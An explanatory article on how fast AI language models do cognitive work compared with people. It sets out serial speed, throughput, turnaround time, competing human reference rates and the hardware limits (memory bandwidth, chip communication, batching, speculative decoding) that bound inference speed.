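# Measuring and Forecasting How Fast AI Does Cognitive Work Compared with Humans

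## What is being compared when AI is called faster than people

The speed of an artificial intelligence (AI) system relative to people is how fast the system does a piece of cognitive work, such as writing, programming or analysis, divided by how fast a person does the same work. Forecasters use this ratio to estimate how much work AI could take on and how much it could speed up research. The ratio for the same system can range from about one to about ten million, mostly because people use the word "speed" for several different quantities.

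### How a language model produces work

The AI systems being compared are mostly large language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next. They process text in tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, according to USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a commission advising the US Congress wrote for non-specialists. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. How text divides into tokens depends on the language and the model, so this ratio varies somewhat.

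A developer first trains the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines training as repeatedly adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Inference is running the trained model to do a job, and the speeds compared here are inference speeds. An instance is one running copy of a model, handling one thread of work. A company can run thousands of instances of the same model at once.

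Computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of them a machine does per second. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a leading model needed between $10^{11}$ and $10^{12}$ FLOP per token in early 2024. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip, does around $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. (Hardware with the capacity of 1,000 such chips is described as 1,000 H100 equivalents.) In principle, one chip can therefore do enough arithmetic for 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. A single instance of such a model ran much slower than that because each token depends on the ones before it. The instance has to produce tokens one after another, which leaves most of the chip's capacity idle unless other instances share it.

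### Four speeds for one report

In a hypothetical example, a consultancy must write a 20-page report for a client, which comes to 10,000 words, or about 13,300 tokens. An analyst needs four eight-hour days to research and write it, and a senior colleague spends a fifth day checking it and sending back corrections.

Serial speed is the rate at which a single instance produces tokens. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measured Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, at up to 69 tokens a second. At that rate, the model produces 20 pages in 3 minutes and 13 seconds. A quick typist, at perhaps a word a second (which human rate to use is a separate question), would need 2 hours and 47 minutes to type the same text, so the AI is a little over 50 times faster.

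However, both the analyst and the model do more than type. Many models first write a long stretch of reasoning, which the user never sees but which OpenAI, for one, counts and bills as output. If the model writes nine tokens of notes, reasoning and abandoned drafts for every token in the report, it needs about 133,000 tokens and 32 minutes.

Throughput is the total output per unit of time of all the instances running on a given stock of hardware. If the consultancy runs 100 instances at 69 tokens a second each, its throughput is 6,900 tokens a second, and it can draft reports for 100 clients in the same 32 minutes. That is about 6,000 times the throughput of one analyst but about 60 times that of a department of 100 analysts, so a throughput ratio means little without the number of people in the comparison. If the consultancy has only one client, 99 of the instances sit idle unless the report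 can be split among them.

Tasks vary widely in how easily they can be split up. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the evaluation organisation METR publishes its measurements, treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or AI instances could share them. Extra instances help much less with debugging a complex system, because each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

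Turnaround time is the clock time from setting the task to having an accepted result, including waiting, checking and rework. The AI's draft of the report is ready after 32 minutes. The senior colleague is busy until the afternoon, then checks the 20 pages against their sources, finds two wrong figures, sends the draft back, and approves the final version at the end of the next day. The AI route takes two days and the human route takes five, so the AI route is 2.5 times as fast.

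The wait can be longer than serial speed suggests, even before anyone checks the output. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Anthropic's next model, Claude Fable 5.2, took an average of 45 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis's benchmark and more than four minutes to produce its first token. Its predecessor could generate all 20 pages in less than four minutes. Anthropic says the new model generates tokens up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). But it produced almost four times as many tokens over the whole benchmark as the median competing system. Anthropic also sells a "Fast mode" that generates tokens up to 2.5 times faster at double the price per token. For the consultancy, a speedup of that size would cut the 32 minutes to 13, but the client would still wait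 two days.

A whole project speeds up even less. Suppose the client wants the report to help decide on a new warehouse, and the decision takes 60 working days, most of them spent collecting data, waiting for the planning office and getting the board together. The AI saves three of those days, so the project runs about 1.05 times as fast. If the board meets on a fixed date, the project doesn't speed up at all.

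All of these ratios are correct, but anyone who quotes the first one, 50, as the project's speed-up overstates it by a factor of nearly 50.

Discussions of AI speed often also mention time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the AI's speed, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may need far less or far more than two hours for a task that takes a person two hours.

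### Chip clocks and neurons

An older argument is based only on the speed of components. The clock in an AI chip ticks about a billion times a second (1 GHz), while neurons in the brain typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second. By that ratio, the machine seems to think at least ten million times faster. A commenter on Erdil's essay recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used this comparison in a 2010 debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

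Erdil answers it by following what a chip does between one token and the next. On an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, fetching a number from the nearest store of memory already takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. The basic operation of a neural network is the multiplication of two matrices, large grids of numbers. These delays and others add up, so that even the smallest multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, which is more than 6,000 ticks. One large enough to make good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. A typical language model has on the order of 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that have to follow one another, so for a single token

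$$200 \times 100\ \text{microseconds} = 20\ \text{milliseconds},$$

or 50 tokens a second. At the A100's clock rate that is 28 million ticks per token, which more than uses up the supposed ten-million-fold advantage. The estimate is crude, and hardware has moved on since, but it landed in the right region: the measured figure for Fable 5.1 is 69.

As one commenter pointed out, the time between two firings of a neuron does not correspond to any useful unit of thought, and neither does a chip's clock cycle. Clock rates are useful for comparing the speed of one fixed circuit at different settings, since a circuit run at a thousandth of the clock rate works at a thousandth of the speed. But a brain and a chip are different circuits, so the ratio of a chip's clock rate to a neuron's firing rate does not show which thinks faster.

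Choosing a replacement is harder, and the essay and its critics disagree about it. Erdil wants to compare throughput, measured in arithmetic operations per second. He uses the common estimate that the brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, about the same as an H100, though the brain uses 20 watts and the chip uses 700. A brain would therefore have enough capacity to run a language model of early 2024 at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, and Erdil saw "no meaningful sense" in which the models of that time thought faster than people. On his view, the relevant comparison is between all the AIs in the world and all the people. Eight billion brains come to $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP/s, and if AIs together did orders of magnitude more than that, it would be fair to call their cognition faster.

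The commenter who had objected to the neuron figure replied that Erdil's own 50 tokens a second already shows a large serial advantage, since it comes to about five lines of code a second, or 18,000 an hour, easily 100 times what a programmer writes unaided. He conceded that models at the time could write little beyond boilerplate. Erdil answered that you can have almost any token rate you like if you don't care how useful the tokens are. A smaller model is faster than a larger one, and a calculator is faster than either. GPT-4 took longer per token than GPT-3.5, yet it "thinks faster" on a hard problem.

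Erdil is right that a speed ratio means nothing until one fixes the standard of quality the work has to meet. His replacement measure is shakier. The figure of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is an estimate of the brain's own computation, and, as the same commenter objected, a different process might get the same results with far less arithmetic. Throughput also isn't what most people mean by thinking fast. A town has far more brainpower than any one of its inhabitants and gets more done if the work can be shared out, but it doesn't think faster than they do. In a job like the debugging example, where each step has to wait for the last, more throughput can't make up for slow serial speed.

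The reply is right that the serial advantage was real even in 2024 (Erdil put it at about twentyfold over a fast typist), and its concession about boilerplate is now out of date. METR tests AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions with software tools, on programming and research tasks that take human experts hours. By May 2026 it was warning that its tasks could no longer give reliable time horizons above 16 hours. But the hundredfold figure is for lines of code and doesn't hold for finished work. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete successfully. It attributes this largely to agents taking fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and look up less. Writing code faster is only part of the reason, so tokens per second would not have predicted this speedup.

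Perhaps the most useful suggestion was another commenter's proposal to compare times only on tasks that both sides can do, preferably the hardest of those. A system that can't do a task is neither faster nor slower at it. He estimated that the language models of 2024 did such tasks at 10 to 100 times human speed, but expected the lead to shrink, or even reverse, on difficult problems if AIs came to rely on long searches for better answers. Chess is a disputed precedent. Erdil held that programs on ordinary computers in 1997 could match the best humans only if they had orders of magnitude more time, while another participant doubted that extra time would have been enough. Fable 5.2 similarly trades time for quality, taking 45 minutes per task.

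### The order of measurement

Measurement proceeds in steps from the single instance to the finished project. Each step uses the result of the one before, so an error in the human rate at the start affects every later step.

1. Choose the human rate: whose, at what activity, and over a minute or a working day.
2. Clock one instance of the model, in tokens per second, on the service that will actually run it.
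3. Time people and AI on the same tasks, to the same standard of quality. Record the tokens per human-hour as well, that is, how many tokens the AI uses to do work that takes a person one hour.
4. Count how many instances the available hardware can run, and price their work. The useful unit is the worker-equivalent, the amount of AI output that matches one person's working day on tasks the AI can do. An agent-workday is only eight hours of an agent's running time, whatever it achieves in them.
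5. Work out how much of that parallel capacity the job can absorb, given the steps that have to wait for other steps or for a person's approval.
6. Measure uplift, the factor by which people or organisations work faster with AI than without it.
7. Project the figures forward, and check earlier projections against events. One way to score them is the pace multiplier: actual progress divided by the progress that the forecast predicted for the same period.

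## Choosing a human rate to compare with

Published human rates range from 160 words a minute for speech to 4,200 for thought written out in full. They differ so widely because they measure different activities. Two other measures, bits per second and FLOP/s, don't count words.

### Speaking, reading and inner speech

Normal speech runs at 120 to 200 words a minute and skilled reading at 250 to 350, according to the psychologists Keith Rayner and Charles Clifton in 2009. The usual round figures are 160 for speech and 300 for reading. People can still follow recordings played at twice normal speed or more, so listening can reach about 400 words a minute.

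None of these is a rate of thinking, so forecasters have turned to an experiment by Korba (1990), who asked people to solve short verbal problems in their heads. After each problem, they reported the inner speech they had used in its original clipped form, then expanded it into a full statement of how they had reached the answer. Dividing each word count by the time spent solving the problem gives about 380 words a minute for the clipped version and about 4,200 for the full one. At those rates, someone who solved a problem in six seconds would have reported 38 words of inner speech and used 420 words to explain them. Korba also recorded the faint muscle activity that accompanies silent speech to check the self-reports.

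Korba's figure of 4,200 words a minute is based on people's full statements of their thoughts, and nobody hears 70 words a second in their head. Lœvenbruck, Grandchamp and colleagues (2018), in *A Cognitive Neuroscience View of Inner Language*, take the result as evidence that inner speech is condensed, with words and grammar left out. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, had 20 adults time themselves producing full sentences silently and aloud. The silent sentences were only slightly faster, whereas 4,200 words a minute would be 26 times the speaking rate. The full statements in Korba's study may also contain reasoning that people supplied afterwards. For example, a doctor who recognises a rash at a glance could write a page explaining the diagnosis without having thought all of it at the time.

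The 380 figure has weaknesses too, because it depends on people's memory of their inner speech during short puzzles. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, nevertheless used it as the human thinking rate in his 2023 forecast of what language models would be like in 2030. (He dated Korba's study to 2016, which can make it hard to find.) He chose it because most of the candidates fall between 300 and 400. Reading, listening and clipped inner speech are all in or near that range, and only speaking and the full statements are well outside it. His rate is a sensible convention rather than a measurement of how fast people think.

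At OpenAI's rule of thumb of four tokens to three words, the rate in tokens is

$$380 \times \tfrac{4}{3} \approx 507\ \text{tokens a minute},$$

which Steinhardt rounds to 500. An eight-hour day then comes to

$$500 \times 60 \times 8 = 240{,}000\ \text{tokens}.$$

Steinhardt suspected that 1.5 or even 2 tokens per word would be more realistic, which would raise the day's total to about 270,000 or 360,000 tokens. The calculation also assumes eight hours of unbroken verbal thought, which no office worker manages. He also had reservations about comparing words at all, because a model's output is finished writing, and some of it, such as code or arguments with references, takes people far longer to produce than ordinary prose. On the other hand, models are wordy, so each of their words conveys less.

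### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, tried to put all human activities on one scale by measuring information. One bit is the answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question, so picking one item out of 1,024 takes ten bits. To get a rate, they ask how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, and they ignore any variation that makes no difference to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. An advanced typist produces two words a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives

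$$2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \text{bits/s}.$$

Slow fingers do not seem to explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, and one record holder inspected it in about 5.5 seconds, taking in 11.8 bits a second. A champion at memorising shuffled cards reached about 18. The figure of 10 bits a second is an order of magnitude, and Zheng and Meister's table runs from 5 for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with reading at 28 to 45 and speech at 39. The senses take in around a billion bits a second.

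Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist whom the paper thanks but who took no part in it, told Scientific American that the work seems to reveal a fundamental limit on the brain. Another neuroscientist, Britton Sauerbrei, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but objected that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates, as Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has a stake in the matter, puts a number on the body's side of this. If 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions, and each changes ten times a second, a description of posture needs

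$$14 \times \log_2 10 \times 10 \approx 465\ \text{bits/s}.$$

That sum assumes that every joint moves independently. People coordinate their joints when they walk, so the true figure for walking must be lower, though it could still be well above 10.

Zheng and Meister reply to a version of the objection in which the eye's unconscious intake shapes the brain. Kittens raised among vertical stripes develop altered visual circuits, but by their estimate the change in the range of angles amounts to only about two bits in total. Their reply addresses learning, not Sauerbrei's point about movement, though walking matters little for a comparison with AI at writing or programming. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) raises a more relevant reservation. All the existing estimates come from people acting through an ordinary body on a fixed task, so a faster internal stream of plans or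 meanings could exist behind the behaviour. Its size is an open empirical question.

Even if the human figure of 10 bits a second is right, it is of limited use for comparing people with language models. At 69 tokens a second, Claude Fable 5.1 writes about 52 words, or 259 characters. At one bit per character, that is 26 times the human rate. Comparing its word rate with that of the two-words-a-second typist gives the same ratio, because the bits are only words multiplied by a constant. The measure also leaves out deliberation. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 30 legal moves has produced about five bits, or 0.008 bits a second. A program that picks a move at random in a millisecond has a far higher rate, even though it would lose the game.

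### The brain as a computer

Erdil's figure of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for the brain, about the capacity of one H100, is in the middle of a wide range. *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on limiting machines to human abilities, cites one estimate of 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or $10^{14}$ instructions a second, based on the computing a robot needs to find edges in an image. It also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of at most about $10^{17}$ operations a second, based on the number of synapses, the connections between neurons. Instructions, operations and FLOP are only loosely equivalent, but if one treats them as the same, an H100 could have the capacity of anywhere from a hundredth of a brain to ten brains. Any forecast that converts chips into people this way has the same thousandfold uncertainty.

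### One model against six yardsticks

At its measured 69 tokens a second, Fable 5.1 produces 4,140 tokens a minute. The table divides that by each human rate.

| Human yardstick | Human rate | Tokens a minute | Model's rate divided by human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, one word a second | 60 words a minute | 80 | 52 |
| Speaking | 160 words a minute | 213 | 19 |
| Reading | 300 words a minute | 400 | 10 |
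| Condensed inner speech | 380 words a minute | 507 | 8 |
| The same thought in full | 4,200 words a minute | 5,600 | 0.74 |
| Brain running a language model | $10^{15}$ FLOP/s | 60,000 to 600,000 | 0.007 to 0.07 |

The last row assumes that Fable 5.1 needs as much arithmetic per token as Erdil's models of early 2024, which may be far from true. Even without that row, the same model is either 52 times as fast as a person or about a quarter slower, depending on the human rate used.

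All these ratios compare only rates, such as words per minute, but the time saved also depends on how many tokens the job takes. For the consultancy's report, the analyst's four days come to 960,000 tokens of inner speech at 500 tokens a minute. The AI needed 133,000 tokens for its draft, about a seventh as many. Because its token rate is also about eight times the human one, it finishes in a sixtieth of the analyst's time.

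### Do tokens keep pace with human effort?

A forecaster could convert a model's token count into human time if the two rose and fell together. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT tested whether they do by giving the same problems to people and to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They timed the people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the effort a problem takes, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Of the seven types of problem, arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens. The ARC challenge, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, took the most of both.

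*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that for one of the models, DeepSeek-R1, average tokens and average human times across the seven types had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. That figure rests on only seven points, which range from sums to grid puzzles. Among individual problems of the same type, the correlation averaged 0.57. Token counts therefore account for roughly a third of the variation in human time within a type, so they are a poor guide to how long any one problem will take a person.

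Critics soon questioned what the match between trace length and human times means. Hu and Wang describe an experiment in which Vankov and colleagues changed the reasoning-effort setting of the model GPT-OSS-120B. The change had almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks, and the model produced long traces even for problems like 2 + 2. Vankov and colleagues concluded that trace length may reflect learned wordiness. Hu and Wang ran that model and a smaller one at three effort settings and found that the match with human times hardly changed. This is only weak support for the match, because on arithmetic the setting barely changed the number of tokens. Their finer comparison of easier and harder sums, such as those without and with carrying, is more convincing. The harder sums, which also take people longer, took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons.

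Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, also found the relation outside the original tasks, in three models solving problems that require finding the most likely explanation of some facts. But the relation depends on how a model was trained. In earlier work that Hu and Wang cite, models trained to copy another model's reasoning traces matched human times much less well (0.34 on average) than the models they copied (0.64). The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports that the order reversed on a small benchmark that left out proprietary models.

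The main limitation for estimating speed is that the correlation doesn't give the number of tokens per human-hour. If a model used a thousand times as many tokens on every problem, it would be a thousand times slower, but the correlation would be exactly the same. The MIT study supports the idea that models tend to use more tokens on work that is harder for people, but it doesn't show that people and models think alike. De Varda notes that the traces often contain errors and nonsense even when the answer is right, and he suspects that neither models nor people do the real computation in language. If he is right, words per minute are a loose proxy for thought in both.

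### Which yardstick for which question

Reading speed is the right comparison when someone is waiting for text to appear on a screen. A person reading 300 words a minute takes in about seven tokens a second, so faster output doesn't help someone who reads every word. For a voice assistant, the limit is speaking or listening speed. Bits per second are useful for tasks that require a stream of quick choices, such as the video game StarCraft, whose tournaments admit programs only if they act no faster than humans can sustain. Brain FLOP/s are suited to comparisons of total computing capacity, provided the thousandfold range of estimates is included.

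The 380 figure is for rough conversions between a stock of tokens and years of human thinking when nobody has timed the work. Rerunning such an estimate at 160 and at 4,200 is a useful check on whether the conclusion depends on the rate chosen.

Timing people and AI on the same piece of work is usually the safest way to find out how much sooner AI would finish it. Timing doesn't require anyone to decide how much a word of thought should count, and it reflects both how many tokens the AI produces and how fast it produces them. It also works where no words-per-minute figure applies. *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism* compares models with people at rating home videos. The models took between 15 and 61 seconds per video, against 5 to 10 minutes for a person, so the slowest was still about 5 to 10 times as fast. The fastest was 20 to 40 times as fast, but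 its accuracy was 80%, against 89.6% for the slowest. A table of words per minute would not have shown that trade-off. But the result is narrow, because times for rating videos reveal little about how fast the same models would write the consultancy's report.

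## Measuring the speed of a single AI instance

The comparisons so far have used a speed of 69 tokens a second for Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis has also published lower figures for the model, 66 in *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* and 62 in *Claude Fable 5.1*. This spread matters little compared with the choice of human rate, but different measurement methods can produce much larger gaps.

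### Separating the wait from the rate

Someone who sends a model a request first waits for it to start and then sees tokens arrive at a fairly steady rate. If the wait is $a$ seconds and the rate is $r$ tokens a second, an answer of $n$ tokens takes

$$T(n) = a + \frac{n}{r}.$$

The wait, or time to first token, includes network travel time, any queue, and the time the model needs to process the prompt. A longer prompt therefore lengthens the wait, while a longer answer adds to the time after the first token. Finn explains in *How fast can an LLM go?* that a model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, unlike those of its answer.

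Dividing tokens by total time mixes the initial wait with the generation rate. Suppose a service has a wait of 2 seconds and a rate of 50 tokens a second. An answer of 100 tokens takes 4 seconds, which looks like 25 tokens a second. An answer of 1,900 tokens takes 40 seconds, which looks like 47.5. The longer answer's 1,800 extra tokens took 36 extra seconds, or 0.02 seconds each, which gives the true rate of 50 tokens a second. With more than two lengths, a linear regression of total time on answer length finds the straight line closest to all the points. The slope of the line is the time per token and its intercept is the wait.

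Steinhardt's 2023 forecast relied on a test of this kind, which Lev McKinney ran in early April of that year. McKinney asked each model to count upwards, cut it off after a set number of tokens (from 100 to 1,900, in steps of 100), and fitted a line to the times. GPT-4 generated 493 tokens a minute, or about 8 a second, and GPT-3.5 Turbo generated 1,641 a minute. GPT-4 had sped up to about 12 tokens a second by the time Steinhardt published, so speed measurements should be reported with the date as well as the model name.

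Not all published speeds are measured this way. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* defines output speed as output tokens divided by the total time of the request, including the wait. By that definition, the imaginary service above would score from 25 to nearly 50, depending on the length of its answers.

### Why a fast model can be slow to finish

The first token from a reasoning model is often part of its hidden reasoning, so Artificial Analysis also reports the time to the first *answer* token. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for an OpenAI model from September 2026 at five effort settings, which control how much the model reasons. (OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.)

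| Effort | Tokens a second | Seconds to first answer token | Minutes per benchmark task | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 | 3 | 3.1 | 43 |
| Medium | 46 | 6 | 6.6 | 52 |
| High | 48 | 37 | 8.0 | 55 |
| Extra high | 47 | 97 | 9.4 | 55 |
| Maximum | 45 | 200 | 19.2 | 57 |

The model takes six times as long per task at maximum effort as at low effort, although its token rate barely changes. At 45 tokens a second, a 200-second delay corresponds to about 9,000 tokens of reasoning before the user sees any output. Moving from extra high to maximum effort doubles the time and raises the score by two points. Longer times do not always come with higher scores. The longest time in Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* is 63.5 minutes per task, for Upstage's Solar Pro 4, which scored 14.

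These times still leave something out. Artificial Analysis calculates them by dividing the number of output tokens by the output speed, so they don't include the time an agent spends waiting for its tools. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in 30 steps. In each step it takes 2 seconds to start, writes 300 tokens at 60 a second, and then runs a set of software tests for 20 seconds. The job takes

$$30 \times (2 + 5 + 20) = 810\ \text{seconds},$$

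or 13.5 minutes, of which the model spends two and a half writing. A service with 2.5 times the token rate would save 90 seconds, or 11%.

A model with a lower token rate can finish a task sooner. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulations of computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software through the screen. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and the older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes, although Artificial Analysis measured the newer model at under 50 tokens a second and the older one at 75.

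### Reading the weights

Memory sets the first limit on serial speed. To produce a token, a chip has to read from its memory every weight that the model uses, and it has to read them all again for the next token. If the weights take up $W$ bytes and the chip can read $B$ bytes a second (its memory bandwidth), then

$$\text{tokens a second} \le \frac{B}{W}.$$

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, puts the bandwidth of the H100 at 3.3 terabytes, or 3,300 gigabytes, a second. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights. At one byte per weight they take up 70 gigabytes and just fit in the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory. One H100 can therefore run the model at no more than

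$$\frac{3{,}300}{70} \approx 47\ \text{tokens a second}.$$

Erdil assumes that chips sustain about 75% of their rated bandwidth, which would lower the figure to 35 tokens per second. Arithmetic takes up little of the time. Each token requires two operations per weight, or $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ in total, and an H100 performs about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second on one-byte numbers. The arithmetic therefore takes 0.07 milliseconds per token, while reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds.

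An operator can raise the limit by storing each weight in fewer bits, usually at some risk to quality, or by spreading the weights over several chips that read their shares at the same time. Eight H100s have eight times the bandwidth of one, enough for 377 tokens a second if exchanging results between chips took no time.

### Depth and communication between chips

Exchanging results does take time, and a deep model needs many exchanges. Erdil counts four successive matrix multiplications in each layer. Chips that share a multiplication must combine their results before the next one can start, and each hop from chip to chip takes about a microsecond. In his simplest model, a network of $L$ layers on $N$ chips needs

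$$t = 4L \times 2\,\mu\text{s} \times (\sqrt{N} - 1) + \frac{W}{N B}$$

per token. The first term is communication and the second is reading the weights. Adding chips shrinks the second term but increases the first, so even a customer who doesn't care about cost has a best number of chips. For Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers and two bytes per weight, that number is 26. Communication then takes 2.6 milliseconds and reading 1.6, which allows 234 tokens a second. On 100 chips, the same formula gives only 162.

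Because of these delays, faster memory helps less than the bandwidth limit suggests. In Erdil's approximation for large models, speed rises with the cube root of bandwidth, so eight times the bandwidth only doubles speed. Adding layers slows a model more than widening them does. Doubling the number of layers doubles the time per token, while doubling their width multiplies it by about 1.6.

When models grow in both depth and width at the usual proportions, their speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights. Google's PaLM models come close to this rule. Their best times per token were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds at 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, and extrapolating from the smallest model gives 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. In McKinney's 2023 tests of small open models on a single A100, speed fell slightly more steeply with size, with an exponent of 0.6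 instead of 0.5.

### Using fewer weights, or using them less often

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion weights, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and runs at 78.1 tokens a second. At one byte per weight, the model would fill the memory of 20 H100s. If those chips served a single user, they would read only 49 gigabytes per token, so their combined memory bandwidth of 66 terabytes a second would allow about 1,350 tokens a second.

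With many users the advantage disappears, because their tokens need different experts. If a model uses one expert in 32 and the choice is random, the share of experts that a batch of $b$ tokens needs is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{32}\right)^{b},$$

which is 3% for one token, 64% for 32 and 96% for 100. Reading all 1.6 terabytes takes those 20 chips 24 milliseconds, so the limit drops to 41 tokens a second. DeepSeek's service is nearly twice as fast as that. It presumably spreads the model over more or faster chips, stores the weights more compactly, or produces more than one token per reading.

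Speculative decoding is a way of doing the last of these. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. That pass takes about as long as producing a single token, since most of the time is spent on reading weights and on communication. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, then replaces that token with its own. The rejection test ensures that the output has the same statistical distribution as text generated by the large model alone.

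Suppose the small model drafts five tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance. On Erdil's formula, one pass then yields on average

$$\frac{1 - 0.8^5}{1 - 0.8} \approx 3.4\ \text{tokens}.$$

If the large model needs 20 milliseconds per pass and the small one 2 milliseconds per token, a round takes 30 milliseconds, or about 9 milliseconds per token instead of 20. Erdil measured acceptance rates between 70% and 90% for pairs of Llama models. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a plain-language summary of his work, concludes that the technique can double the speed of a large model at no extra cost.

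Speculative decoding also makes speed harder to measure. Counting upwards is so predictable that a small model would draft nearly every token correctly, so McKinney's test would overstate the speed of ordinary writing on a service that uses the technique.

### Batching

In *How Fast Can We Perform a Forward Pass?*, Steinhardt (2022) calculates how much capacity an A100 chip wastes when it runs a small 16-layer network for one user at a time. A single input takes 330 microseconds, nearly all of it spent reading the weights. The arithmetic needs only 1.6 microseconds, so the chip runs at 0.5% of its capacity and its owner overpays by a factor of 200. If the chip processes 256 inputs together, it reads the weights once for the whole batch. The arithmetic then takes 400 microseconds and keeps the chip fully busy, and each input takes only 70 microseconds longer than it would alone.

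On an H100 with one-byte weights, arithmetic and reading take equally long at a batch of

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{15}}{2 \times 3.3 \times 10^{12}} \approx 300\ \text{requests}.$$

With a batch of 300 requests, Llama 3 70B would produce about 14,000 tokens a second in total, and each user would still get 47. A larger batch would slow every user down without raising the total. However, a real service can't fit 300 requests on that chip, because the model keeps intermediate results for all the text in each conversation, and the weights leave only 10 gigabytes of memory for them. The chip also has to reread those results for every new token, so long conversations run more slowly than short ones.

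### Exchanging copies for speed

Steinhardt also worked out how much throughput an operator has to give up to make each instance faster. Suppose each chip holds a square block of a large weight matrix, $m$ numbers on a side, and multiplies it by a batch of $m$ inputs. The arithmetic grows with $m^3$, but the data the chip must read and send grows only with $m^2$. Suppose also that $m$ starts just large enough to keep the chip fully busy, and the operator then shrinks both the block and the batch by a factor of $k$.

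1. Each chip now has $k^3$ times less arithmetic to do but only $k^2$ times less data to move. Moving data becomes the bottleneck, so each multiplication takes $1/k^2$ of the time and the model runs $k^2$ times faster.
2. Covering the whole matrix with smaller blocks takes $k^2$ times as many chips, and they serve a batch $k$ times smaller. On a fixed stock of chips, the number of instances running at once therefore falls by $k^2 \times k = k^3$.
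3. Total output is the number of instances multiplied by their speed, so it changes by $k^2/k^3 = 1/k$.

An operator can exchange $k^3$ parallel copies of a model for one copy that runs $k^2$ times as fast. With $k = 5$, one instance replaces 125 and runs 25 times as fast, so total output falls to a fifth. In his forecast for 2030, Steinhardt took the human rate of thought to be 380 words a minute and used this exchange to argue that a model thinking five times as fast as a person could run at 125 times human speed for five times the cost.

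The derivation leaves out latency, the fixed delay in each exchange between chips. Steinhardt acknowledged that it would eventually stop the speed-up, and his own figures suggest that it does so early. He estimated that a multiplication on a cluster of A100s would take 4 to 5 microseconds in practice, about 1.5 of which is latency. If the total is 4.5, setting $k = 5$ cuts the other 3 microseconds to 0.12 but leaves the latency alone:

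$$\frac{4.5}{0.12 + 1.5} \approx 2.8.$$

The model would run 2.8 times as fast instead of 25 times. Each chip would still do only 1/125 of the arithmetic per multiplication, so total output would fall to about 1/45 instead of 1/5. Even these estimates are optimistic, because the arrangement needs 25 times as many chips and latency grows with the number of chips.

Erdil's full model, which includes these delays, leaves little room for more speed on H100s. At a reasonable compromise between cost and speed, Llama 3.1 405B generates 61 tokens a second on 8 chips serving 58 requests at once, at a cost of $1.31 per million tokens. Its maximum speed at any price is 122 tokens a second, on 48 chips serving one request. At Erdil's rental price of $2 per chip per hour, doubling the speed this way raises the cost 167-fold, to about $219 per million tokens. For the other four language models he examined,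 the maximum speed is only 1.6 to 1.9 times the economical one.

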